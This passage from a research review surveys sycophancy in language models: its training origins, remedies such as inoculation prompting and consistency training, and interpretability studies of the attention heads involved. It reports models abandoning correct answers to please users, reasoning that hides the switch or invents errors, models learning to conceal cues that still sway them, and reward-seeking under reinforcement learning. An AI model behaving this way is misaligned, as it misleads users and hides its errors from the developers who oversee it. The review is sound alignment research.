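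This rules out preference training as the cause of both failures. A weaker explanation, that both begin when a model learns to imitate text, is still possible. The SFT results make it more plausible than it would be if sycophancy appeared only with preference training. But imitation accounts for nearly everything a model learns before reinforcement learning, so a shared origin there is only weak evidence of a shared cause.

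The checkpoint studies measured agreement but not performance on perturbed problems, so they can't settle whether the two failures share a cause. They do show that agreement can change while ordinary ability stays about the same. Between SFT and the final checkpoint, Olmo 3's accuracy on a broad knowledge test went from 56.3% to 58.0%, while its rate of giving way to challenges that didn't name an answer more than doubled. If brittle reasoning had the same cause as this later increase, performance on perturbed problems should have worsened over the same stages.

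Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers could add reasoning shortcuts later. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses how strategies compete during this kind of training, using equations like those biologists use for competing populations. In its analysis, a strategy that gives correct answers can still lose ground to others if it applies less generally. That would help against a narrow trick such as using every number, but it could also leave a model with fewer methods to fall back on.

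### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Whether reinforcement learning removes shortcuts may depend on how varied the tasks are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader rewards and provides it, a strategy that can succeed on any task.

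Simple arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a trick works on one kind of task and a general strategy works on all of them. The trick starts with weight 0.1 and the general strategy with 0.001. Training multiplies a strategy's weight by e^6, or about 403, if it earns reward throughout. With only one kind of task, both weights grow by this factor, so the trick's stays 100 times as large. With ten kinds, each trick earns reward only a tenth of the time, so its weight grows by e^0.6, to 0.18. The general strategy's weight grows to 0.40 and overtakes it.

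The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diversity it needs to become dominant, but enough diversity can make up for a very low starting probability.

Varied training could favor careful reasoning as a general strategy, since it also earns reward on every task if the grader is accurate. Such training might then remove narrow reasoning shortcuts while strengthening a habit of pleasing the grader, and the two failures would change in opposite directions. Training would strengthen agreement with users only if graders tended to reward it, which a program that checks answers does not do.

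Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later checkpoints of one OpenAI training run sided more with what they had learned about their grader's wishes. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards but did not replicate the effect. That stage also did not make Olmo 3 less sycophantic. Its sycophancy rate on SycEval rose from 63.8% to 67.9%, and its rate under challenges that did not name an answer stayed at about a third.

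## Training the agreement shortcut in and taking it out

Blank and colleagues could not trace Olmo 3's sycophancy to any visible feature of its preference data. Researchers have learned more from a small arithmetic experiment in which they chose the correlation themselves and then tried to undo its effect.

### A user who is always right

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on problems about the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two others exactly. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in the rest the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answer was always correct, so the training data contained no response that corrected a user.

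In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment, using 1,000 examples that all contained a proposed answer. In one, a user studying number theory thinks the GCD of 192 and 160 is 32. The reply praises the user's reasoning and then checks the answer with Euclid's method. Since 192 = 160 × 1 + 32 and 160 = 32 × 5 + 0, the last nonzero remainder is 32, and the user is right.

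Both groups then tested the model on wrong proposals. Azarbal and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so each confirmation was sycophantic agreement. Training improved the model's mathematics, including a related operation that did not appear in the data. It also made the model confirm more false claims about GCD problems, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. The effect was larger for other mathematics than for capitals or medicine, though results varied widely between runs.

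Every label in these data is correct, so raters' preference for flattery can't explain the result. But the labels all fit both "confirm the proposal if it is right" and "confirm every proposal". The replies also give the verdict before the calculation, so a model using the intended rule would have to find the GCD before writing anything.

Azarbal and colleagues also added counterexamples in which the assistant rejects a false claim. Corrections of GCD answers reduced sycophancy on GCD problems, but corrections about capital cities did not, even though the habit of confirming had spread from GCD problems to capitals. The comparison is uneven because the same training run was still teaching the model to confirm GCD answers. The behaviour nevertheless meets all three conditions for a shortcut: the model does well when users are right, makes the predicted error when they are wrong, and makes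 it less often after training on relevant counterexamples.

This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn agreement as a shortcut. It doesn't show how much of an ordinary assistant's sycophancy arises this way, since users in ordinary training data are sometimes wrong.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Wichers and colleagues proposed inoculation prompting, a remedy that leaves the training responses unchanged. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct", to each training prompt, and remove it when they test the model. If the instruction already makes the model agree, training on those responses does little to increase its tendency to agree.

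They sketch this idea in a simple equation. Let T* be the level of agreement that the training data call for, and let T_s be the level that the instruction produces before training. Training with the instruction then changes agreement on ordinary prompts by

k(T* − T_s),

where k measures how well the change carries over once the instruction is gone. Suppose that the data call for agreement every time, that k is 1, and that the model initially agrees with 20% of wrong proposals. Ordinary training would raise this to 100%. If the instruction alone already produces 90% agreement, training adds only 10 points, and the model ends at 30%.

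In the experiments, most instructions that told the model to treat the user as correct reduced agreement with wrong proposals, on GCD problems and on other tasks. But small changes in wording mattered. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the instruction above made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly did not reduce agreement, which is further evidence that praise and agreement are separate behaviours.

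In the same paper, Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on an ordinary spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern.

| | Agreement with users | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in training | The user's answer is always right | Reviews that mention ambience score higher |
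| Inoculating instruction | Treat the user's answer as correct | Reviews that mention ambience score higher |
| What the test counts | Confirmations of wrong answers | Correct scores when the correlation is reversed |
| Effect of inoculation | Most such instructions reduce agreement | The best instruction recovers most of the lost accuracy |
| Correlation between an instruction's initial effect and its value as a remedy | 0.57 | 0.90 |

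Inoculation worked in both settings, but its effect was more predictable for the reviews. This is only weak evidence for the statistical reading, because inoculation also reduced toxic replies and code written to cheat on tests. It seems to work on many behaviours that a developer can describe and request, so its success doesn't show that a behaviour is a shortcut.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* offers a rival explanation for why inoculation prompting works. It presents evidence that any fixed training prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so the behaviour becomes rarer once the prompt is gone. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", did little to reduce sycophancy. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025),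 trained models on insecure code, which can cause bad behaviour well beyond coding. A prompt that described the behaviour prevented much of this effect, but an irrelevant one did not.

### Less agreement without more correction

In the table, a model does well on the reviews only if it gives the right scores, whereas on the GCD problems a refusal or an evasive reply lowers the sycophancy rate as much as a correction does.

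*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) separates these outcomes on a rebuilt GCD benchmark. It tests 16 instructions in each of two positions, with four training runs per combination. Instructions placed after the user's message worked best, lowering agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average. The best single instruction lowered it by 55.3 points, so the model trained without inoculation must have agreed with more than half of the wrong answers.

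Yet the model actually corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses under every condition. In other responses, it refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided a clear verdict, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning. Such responses appeared whenever agreement fell by at least 10 points. In the apple problem, such a model would stop saying 25 but almost never say 35.

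The equation for inoculation helps explain this. Inoculation limits what a model learns from the training data, but these data contain no corrections, so the model can't learn from them to correct users. At best, it keeps whatever tendency to do so it had before.

The model may also have been unable to find the GCD even when nobody proposed an answer. If so, its confirmations were not sycophantic agreement in the strict sense, and removing the shortcut could not have produced corrections.

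### Breaking the correlation in the data

Developers can also change the training data so that agreeing with the user no longer predicts the right response. In an early version of this method, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth (described in Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*). The method needs examples with known answers, which are easy to produce for arithmetic but not for most open-ended questions.

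Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training, which applies the same idea to preference data. It adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature and labels them at random. For the apple problem, if the user has guessed 25, a suitable pair would be 25 and 30, because both answers are wrong but only 25 agrees with the user.

Random labels give agreement no average lead, but each tie adds to the average square of the difference in agreement, which holds its weight down. In the earlier worked example, raters who rewarded agreement produced a weight of 0.27 on agreement and 0.47 on quality. Suppose a developer adds as many ties as there are ordinary comparisons, each with a squared difference of 1 in agreement. The equations become

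q + 0.5a = 0.6
0.5q + 2a = 0.5

and the weight on agreement falls to 0.11, while the weight on quality rises to 0.54. If the model can't measure quality at all and raters judge only quality, the same ties halve the weight on agreement, from 0.30 to 0.15. Tie training can therefore reduce both kinds of sycophancy, the kind that comes from ambiguous labels and the kind that raters reward. In the second case it overrides the raters, because the developer has decided that agreement should not count.

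Moya and colleagues found that ties reduced reliance on spurious features in linear models, small networks and language models. In the language models, accuracy on data like the training data did not fall. The method is general enough to use on reasoning shortcuts too, but the developer has to know which feature is spurious.

### Training against one cue and testing others

If a single weakness causes both sycophancy and other errors, training a model not to follow a user's guess should also help it resist cues it wasn't trained on. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*.

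They first ask the model a question without a cue and record its reasoning and answer. They then add a user's suggestion to the question and train the model to give the recorded response anyway. The suggested option is random, so it is sometimes correct. Nobody has to know the right answer, because the model's own uncued response is the target.

The researchers then measured eight other biases. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the rate of a particular wrong answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it instead shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of further training on its own responses, but without any cues.

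| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Misleading pattern in examples about bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's own reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
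| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

After consistency training, the average over the eight untrained biases fell from 43 to 27 points. Further training without cues lowered it from 43 to 38, so consistency training accounts for about 11 points of the 16-point drop.

The results for the irrelevant fact and the black square matter most here because neither involves anyone's opinion. The square appeared beside the correct option in the worked examples and then beside a wrong one, a spurious correlation within a single prompt. Training the model not to be swayed by a user's suggestion also made it rely less on the square, so the training did more than remove a tendency to please the user.

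The fact and the square, however, both point to a particular answer. Many perturbed problems contain no such cue, and the benefit of training did not transfer to them. Chua and colleagues had each of 600 questions reworded in ten ways and used entropy to measure how much the model's answers varied. Entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, and it rose by the same amount in the control model. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower score was possible.

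The training that cut the effect of a user's suggestion by 86% did not make answers more stable when only the wording changed. This is the most direct evidence from these remedies on whether sycophancy and brittle reasoning go together. But the test used GPT-3.5, an old model, and entropy measures whether answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. A reworded question also contains no added text to ignore, so there is no reason to expect improvement from a model that has learned to disregard such text.

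### How well the transfer has held up

Consistency training also reduces sycophancy in newer models, though the effect is smaller in models that are less sycophantic to begin with. Irpan and colleagues measured how often models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Consistency training raised this rate from 67.8% to 79.5% in Gemma 3 27B and from 86.0% to 89.2% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, with little change in general knowledge. They also tried DPO, using the model's response without the user's suggestion as the preferred one and its response with the suggestion as the rejected one. DPO raised the rate from 48.9% to 72.0% in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but lowered it from 86.0% to 73.0% in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

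Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested transfer in a different direction. They trained models on one cue, arguments for a wrong answer, and then tested six cues, including a user's suggestion, on very hard questions. Standard consistency training reduced the average effect of the five untrained cues in Llama 3.1 8B. It did not reduce that average in GPT OSS 20B, mainly because that model became much more likely to follow a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

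Standard training also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had swayed them. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions one, and a model can learn to leave the cue out of its response while still being swayed by it. This makes the remaining errors harder for a developer to notice.

Imran and colleagues therefore reward only the rate at which a model gives the cued answer. If that rate is p with the cue and p₀ without it, each response with the cue earns

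−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns 0.14, whether or not it mentions the cue. This method matched standard training on the untrained cues in Llama and did better in GPT OSS 20B. The models mostly continued to mention the cues that swayed them.

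Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of consistency training on the same data: the standard one, the rate-based one, and two that make the model's activations or its attention patterns match those for the uncued prompt. All four reduced the effect of a suggested answer in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but transfer to five other cues was weaker. Standard training barely changed how often Llama followed those cues. The rate-based method transferred best, although Gemma's result came partly from a new habit of answering D, which can look like resistance to cues for A, B or C. Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue.

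In the first of two further tests of what the models had learned, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and added either a correct suggestion or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount, so the models had not learned to check whether a suggestion was right. The training did not require them to, since a model could meet its objective perfectly by ignoring every cue.

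In the second test, the researchers moved the cue, which had always come before the question during training. For cues of similar initial strength, the version that matches activations removed 82% of Llama's cue-following errors when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. The repair therefore behaves like a shortcut, since a rule like "disregard suggestions near the start" would fit the training data but fail when the layout changes.

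The old route from cue to answer also remained in use. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to reset a few of them to their values for the uncued prompt, which corrected 60–91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

More varied training data may explain some of the stronger transfer that Chua and colleagues found. They used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion and placed them at different points in the prompt. When they used only one wording, the average reduction in untrained biases fell from 37% to 20%. The models and tests also differed between the studies, so variety is only one possible explanation.

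### When removing one bias strengthens another

Developers can also correct the reward model instead of the assistant. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for directions linked to known biases in five reward models and ablated them. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark, but it was not effective against sycophancy.

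One possible reason is that a response's length doesn't depend on what the user believes, whereas agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. A single direction for agreement would then include both responses that deserve a high score and responses that don't. Fein and colleagues suggest a related reason, that biases like sycophancy are entangled with quality and with one another.

This entanglement can make a correction backfire. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and added a penalty for length. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. They use the term reward bias substitution for cases where suppressing one spurious feature causes training to reinforce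 another more strongly.

An invented example shows how this could affect sycophancy. Suppose that correcting a user takes more words than agreeing, so that length and agreement have a correlation of −0.5 across an assistant's responses. Suppose also that both are normally distributed, and that the reward gives one point for each standard deviation of either. If training multiplies each response's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, average agreement rises by

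1 − 0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations,

because the reward for length holds it back. If a developer removes the reward for length, agreement rises by a full standard deviation. If the developer replaces it with an equally large penalty, agreement rises by 1.5.

The reward for agreement is the same in all three cases, so checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses would reveal no problem. The extra agreement appears only in what the assistant writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

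Substitution also complicates the comparison with brittle reasoning. Suppressing one of two competing shortcuts can strengthen the other, even when both come from spurious correlations in the same data. So if a remedy for sycophancy leaves reasoning errors unchanged or makes them worse, that result doesn't refute the statistical reading. It is stronger evidence against the machinery reading, under which one repair could help with both.

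## What happens inside a model when it gives way to a user

Consistency training left a few attention heads through which a suggested answer could still reach the output. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how the user's opinion reaches the model's answer along that route. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

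The researchers used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. The model had to answer each question correctly on its own, and still choose the right answer when it was listed under a different letter. Of the questions that Llama passed, 32.8% had at least one wrong option that the model would adopt if the user endorsed it. The researchers kept these questions and wrote three versions of each.

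| Prompt | What changes | Llama's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | D, helium | Yes |
| Opinion | The user says the answer is B | B, hydrogen | No |
| Label-swapped | Helium and hydrogen trade letters, and the user gives no opinion | B, helium | Yes |

The label-swapped prompt is the control because it changes the model's letter from D to B, as the opinion prompt does, but contains no opinion. A component that matters in both prompts probably helps to find answers in general, while one that matters only in the opinion prompt probably has to do with the opinion.

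### From the opinion to the answer

Every prompt ends with "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the model's answer. The model predicts it from the activations at the final token, which means that the user's opinion has to reach that token somehow. Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find out where this happens, copying the final token's activations from the plain run into the opinion run one layer at a time. They scored each layer by

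(Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion),

where Δ is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the user's. Suppose that Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run. If patching a layer brings it to 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching has undone half of the opinion's effect.

In the label-swapped version, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16, then abruptly restored the original letter from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the opinion version, patching began to help at about layer 12. So the final token contains information about the user's opinion for several layers before it contains any answer.

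Results from the logit lens support this. It converts the activations at each layer into scores for the possible answers, as if the model stopped there. All four options stayed close to 25% through layer 16. After that, the correct answer's score rose in the plain run, and the score of the user's answer rose in the opinion run.

Chen and colleagues then patched single attention heads. In the late layers, largely the same heads mattered for the opinion and for the label swap (the two effects had a correlation of 0.85). In the early layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a small group of heads, which they call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. A simple classifier could identify from these heads' output which answer the user had named, but not which answer was correct.

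| Model | Opinion heads patched | Questions on which the model still gave the user's answer | Questions corrected by removing the most effective single head | Largest loss of accuracy without an opinion from removing one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44% | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16% | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8% | 5.3 points |

The researchers selected only questions on which the models gave the user's answer before any intervention. Patching replaces only the part of a head's output that the opinion changed. Ablation removes the whole output, so it is a cruder test but closer to a practical repair. The route is narrow in Llama and wider in the other two models.

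The opinion heads don't simply copy a letter. Eight of Llama's top ten were also in the top ten when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, when the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered, and when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. The heads also failed the standard test for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it.

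Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer instead of the answer itself. To test this, Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Moving a late retrieval head's output made the answer to the original question much more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. One would expect this if the output meant something like "the answer the user named", which refers to nothing in the new prompt.

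In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) show how such a signal could redirect retrieval. They placed persuasive passages for a wrong option before multiple-choice questions. In four model families, a few attention heads in the middle layers copied whichever option they attended to, and the persuasive text changed which option that was. The most important of these heads in Llama 3 is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. Restoring only that head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, and restoring its whole output raised it by 47, so most of the damage came from attending to the wrong option.

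### The same heads before assistant training

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Llama base model, stating the wrong answer as a bare fact because a base model has no consistent representation of a user. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same as in the assistant version. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both models, but the assistant's ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (patching scores of 0.116 and 0.051).

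Some of that difference could come from choosing the heads for their strength in the assistant. Across all early heads, effects in the assistant were only about a third larger. But selection can't explain all of it, because the strongest retrieval heads showed no such gap.

So later training seems to strengthen a route that pretraining already built. This fits the finding that base models often continue a text with whatever answer it suggests. The comparison has only two checkpoints, so it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training strengthened the route.

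### When the user only expresses doubt

A user can also push back without naming an answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the top ten early heads for this kind of pushback were also in the top ten when the user proposed an answer, and the correlation between the two sets of effects fell to 0.27. Some of the heads that pushed the model to change its answer when the user only expressed doubt had the opposite effect when the user named an alternative.

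A classifier could recover the model's original, correct answer from several of these heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress that answer, which allows another to replace it. This is plausible but less well supported than the account of the opinion heads. Patching shows that the suspected suppression heads contribute to the change, and the classifier shows that they carry the original answer, but neither directly shows that they suppress it. Results were similar in Mistral, but Gemma changed its answer too rarely to test.

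If separate heads handle the two kinds of challenge, that would help explain why Tülu 3's responses to them moved in opposite directions when Blank and colleagues retrained the model.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of doubt in two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained classifiers to tell sycophantic replies from firm ones, then used the directions they found to steer the models. The classifiers were almost perfect on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, with 99.6% accuracy at one layer of Gemma. But steering the residual stream did not help Gemma. Steering at most a few dozen attention heads in the middle layers worked better.

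| Intervention | Gemma: correct answers abandoned | Llama: correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Sycophancy direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Sycophancy direction in the heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering along random directions lowered Llama's rate by 9 points, so only about two-thirds of its improvement is specific to the sycophancy direction. In one reply, steering preserved the right answer, that *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, but did not remove the deferential tone. The reply still opened with "You are absolutely correct to question me!"

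The heads that best distinguished the two kinds of reply attended mostly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology. But attention patterns are weak evidence of a cause. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a head whose attention shifted more than any other's when the prompt described a persona that invites sycophancy, yet removing that head barely changed the model's output. Genadi and colleagues' steering results therefore matter more than the attention patterns.

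They also compared their direction with one other researchers had found for truthfulness. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same, and the two directions within heads had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. (A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite.) Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma's answers more accurate but did not stop it from abandoning correct ones. Giving correct answers and keeping them when a user expresses doubt therefore seem to depend on largely different features.

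### What happens to the correct answer

Researchers often say that the user's opinion overrides what the model has learned. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong opinion from the user, and the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models could not answer correctly anyway, so it overstates sycophancy in the strict sense, in which a model abandons a correct answer for the user's wrong one.

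Llama 3.1 8B began to favor one of the two possible answers at around layers 16 to 19. It favored the correct one when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave an opinion, it never strongly preferred the correct answer at any layer. The opinion takes effect early enough to keep the right answer from emerging, so "override" is slightly misleading if it suggests that the model first settles on the right answer and then replaces it.

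Wang and colleagues also tested the late layers by patching in activations from the plain prompt, which cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap induced sycophancy on prompts that contained no opinion. But they patched layer 32, the last one, where the activations are nearly the output. The result confirms that the late layers hold the sycophantic answer but doesn't show where it comes from.

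Even if the correct answer never appears, the model may still contain a signal that the user is wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each, a small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement was false, both when the model judged the statement on its own and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy stayed about the same (69% and 70%).

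Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found the heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so they probably track truth rather than opinion. This seems right, and it makes the two studies complementary. Removing the heads that Chen and colleagues found makes a model less sycophantic, while removing the ones Pandey found makes it more so. The simplest interpretation is that one group of heads brings in the user's answer, another signals that it is false, and the stronger group determines the outcome. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has shown both groups operating in the same model on the same questions.

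Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions in a model's activations for agreeing with false claims and for agreeing with true ones, using simple arithmetic and well-known facts. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered after layer 30. The model repeats the user's claim in both cases, so the difference is whether the claim is true. The direction for praise was almost unrelated to both across all layers.

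Their steering experiments are less decisive than they look. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement raised agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 points across layers and changed the other behaviours by only about 1 point. But the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim, so a direction that made it agree with everything would have had the same result. Steering against genuine agreement has a similar problem, because the model already agreed with almost no false claims and that rate could hardly fall further.

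A harder test, using questions about common misconceptions, avoids much of this difficulty. Qwen agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its responses before steering, so the rate could rise or fall. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement still had 4.5 times as much effect on its target as on the other behaviours, and steering along the direction for genuine agreement had 2.9 times as much. The two kinds of agreement are at least partly separable, which would be surprising if the model no longer distinguished true claims from false ones.

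### Sentences that turn the reasoning

The discussion so far concerns models that answer almost at once. A model that writes out its reasoning first has more chances both to correct an error and to reason its way into one. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) looks for the sentences in this reasoning that determine whether a model gives way to the user, using four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

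In one example, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggests the answer is tidal waves and sedimentation. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. The model reasons correctly at first, but in its fifth sentence it mentions the village and leans towards the user's answer. The odds go from roughly 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 11 to 1 against it.

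Duszenko measured a sentence's importance by having the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 16 of the 20 completions are right without the sentence and 5 are right with it, its importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence that lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points counts as a sycophantic anchor. Anchors were most common 5–15% of the way through the reasoning, and the word "user" appeared ten times as often in them as in the sentences that turned a model towards the right answer.

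In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Duszenko takes this to mean that sycophancy depends on single sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many. But part of the gap may arise because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The models could usually answer these questions, so accuracy was probably already high at the start of a correct response. If it started at 80%, for example, no sentence could raise it by 50 points.

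The word "anchor" also suggests more finality than the data support. Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses, or nearly three per response. Accuracy can fall by 50 points no more than twice without recovering in between, so the model must often have returned to the right answer and lost it again.

Duszenko also argues that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. From the activations at the end of the prompt, a classifier predicted whether an anchor was coming with 55–68% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. With activations from the anchor itself, accuracy rose to 73–78%. The rise is clear, but 68% is noticeably above chance, so in some models the prompt already influences the outcome.

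### When reasoning helps and when it hides the problem

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate answers with written reasoning in six models. The factual questions included about 1,250 mathematics problems. The table shows how often each model replaced a correct answer with one the user had suggested.

| Model | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
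|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic. Even with reasoning, Llama gave up a quarter of its correct answers.

When a model gave way to the user, this was often hard to tell from its reasoning. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and the model then switched to the user's answer in its conclusion. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the user's answer. Response length, vocabulary and sentence structure barely changed, so the style would not alert a reader. Resistance was equally hard to see, because when a suggestion swayed a model's immediate answer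 but not the one it gave after reasoning, the reasoning usually didn't mention the suggestion.

The calculation errors matter for the comparison with brittle reasoning because someone who saw only the solution would take them for ordinary arithmetic errors. Feng and colleagues say the model makes them to support the biased conclusion. Some may instead be ordinary slips that happened to produce the user's answer. Telling the two apart would require comparing them with the errors the same model makes when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer.

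A reversal is easier to interpret, because a model that first reaches the right answer by valid reasoning has shown that it could solve the problem. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, counts it as sycophancy if the model then switches to the user's answer without citing any new visual evidence.

### Reliance on a cue that the model could do without

By definition, a model that agrees sycophantically can answer the question correctly when nobody offers an opinion. In the ablations, removing a single attention head corrected many of Llama's answers, so the model can often still answer correctly when the user does offer one.

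These results don't explain why the model came to rely on the opinion. A pointer to the user's answer could be a shortcut learned from training data in which users were usually right. Or it could be, as Shapira and colleagues argue, part of a general and often useful process for taking in new information, which the model weights too heavily. Chen and colleagues used only false opinions when looking for opinion heads. If removing the heads also kept a model from accepting a justified correction, that would favour the second explanation.

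The mechanism also fits only some reasoning errors. In the apple problem, the user's guess of 25 is already in the prompt, so the model can retrieve it. The wrong answer of 30, which comes from subtracting the small apples, isn't in the prompt, so the model has to calculate it. Heads that mark an answer for retrieval could produce the 25, but they couldn't produce the 30 by themselves.

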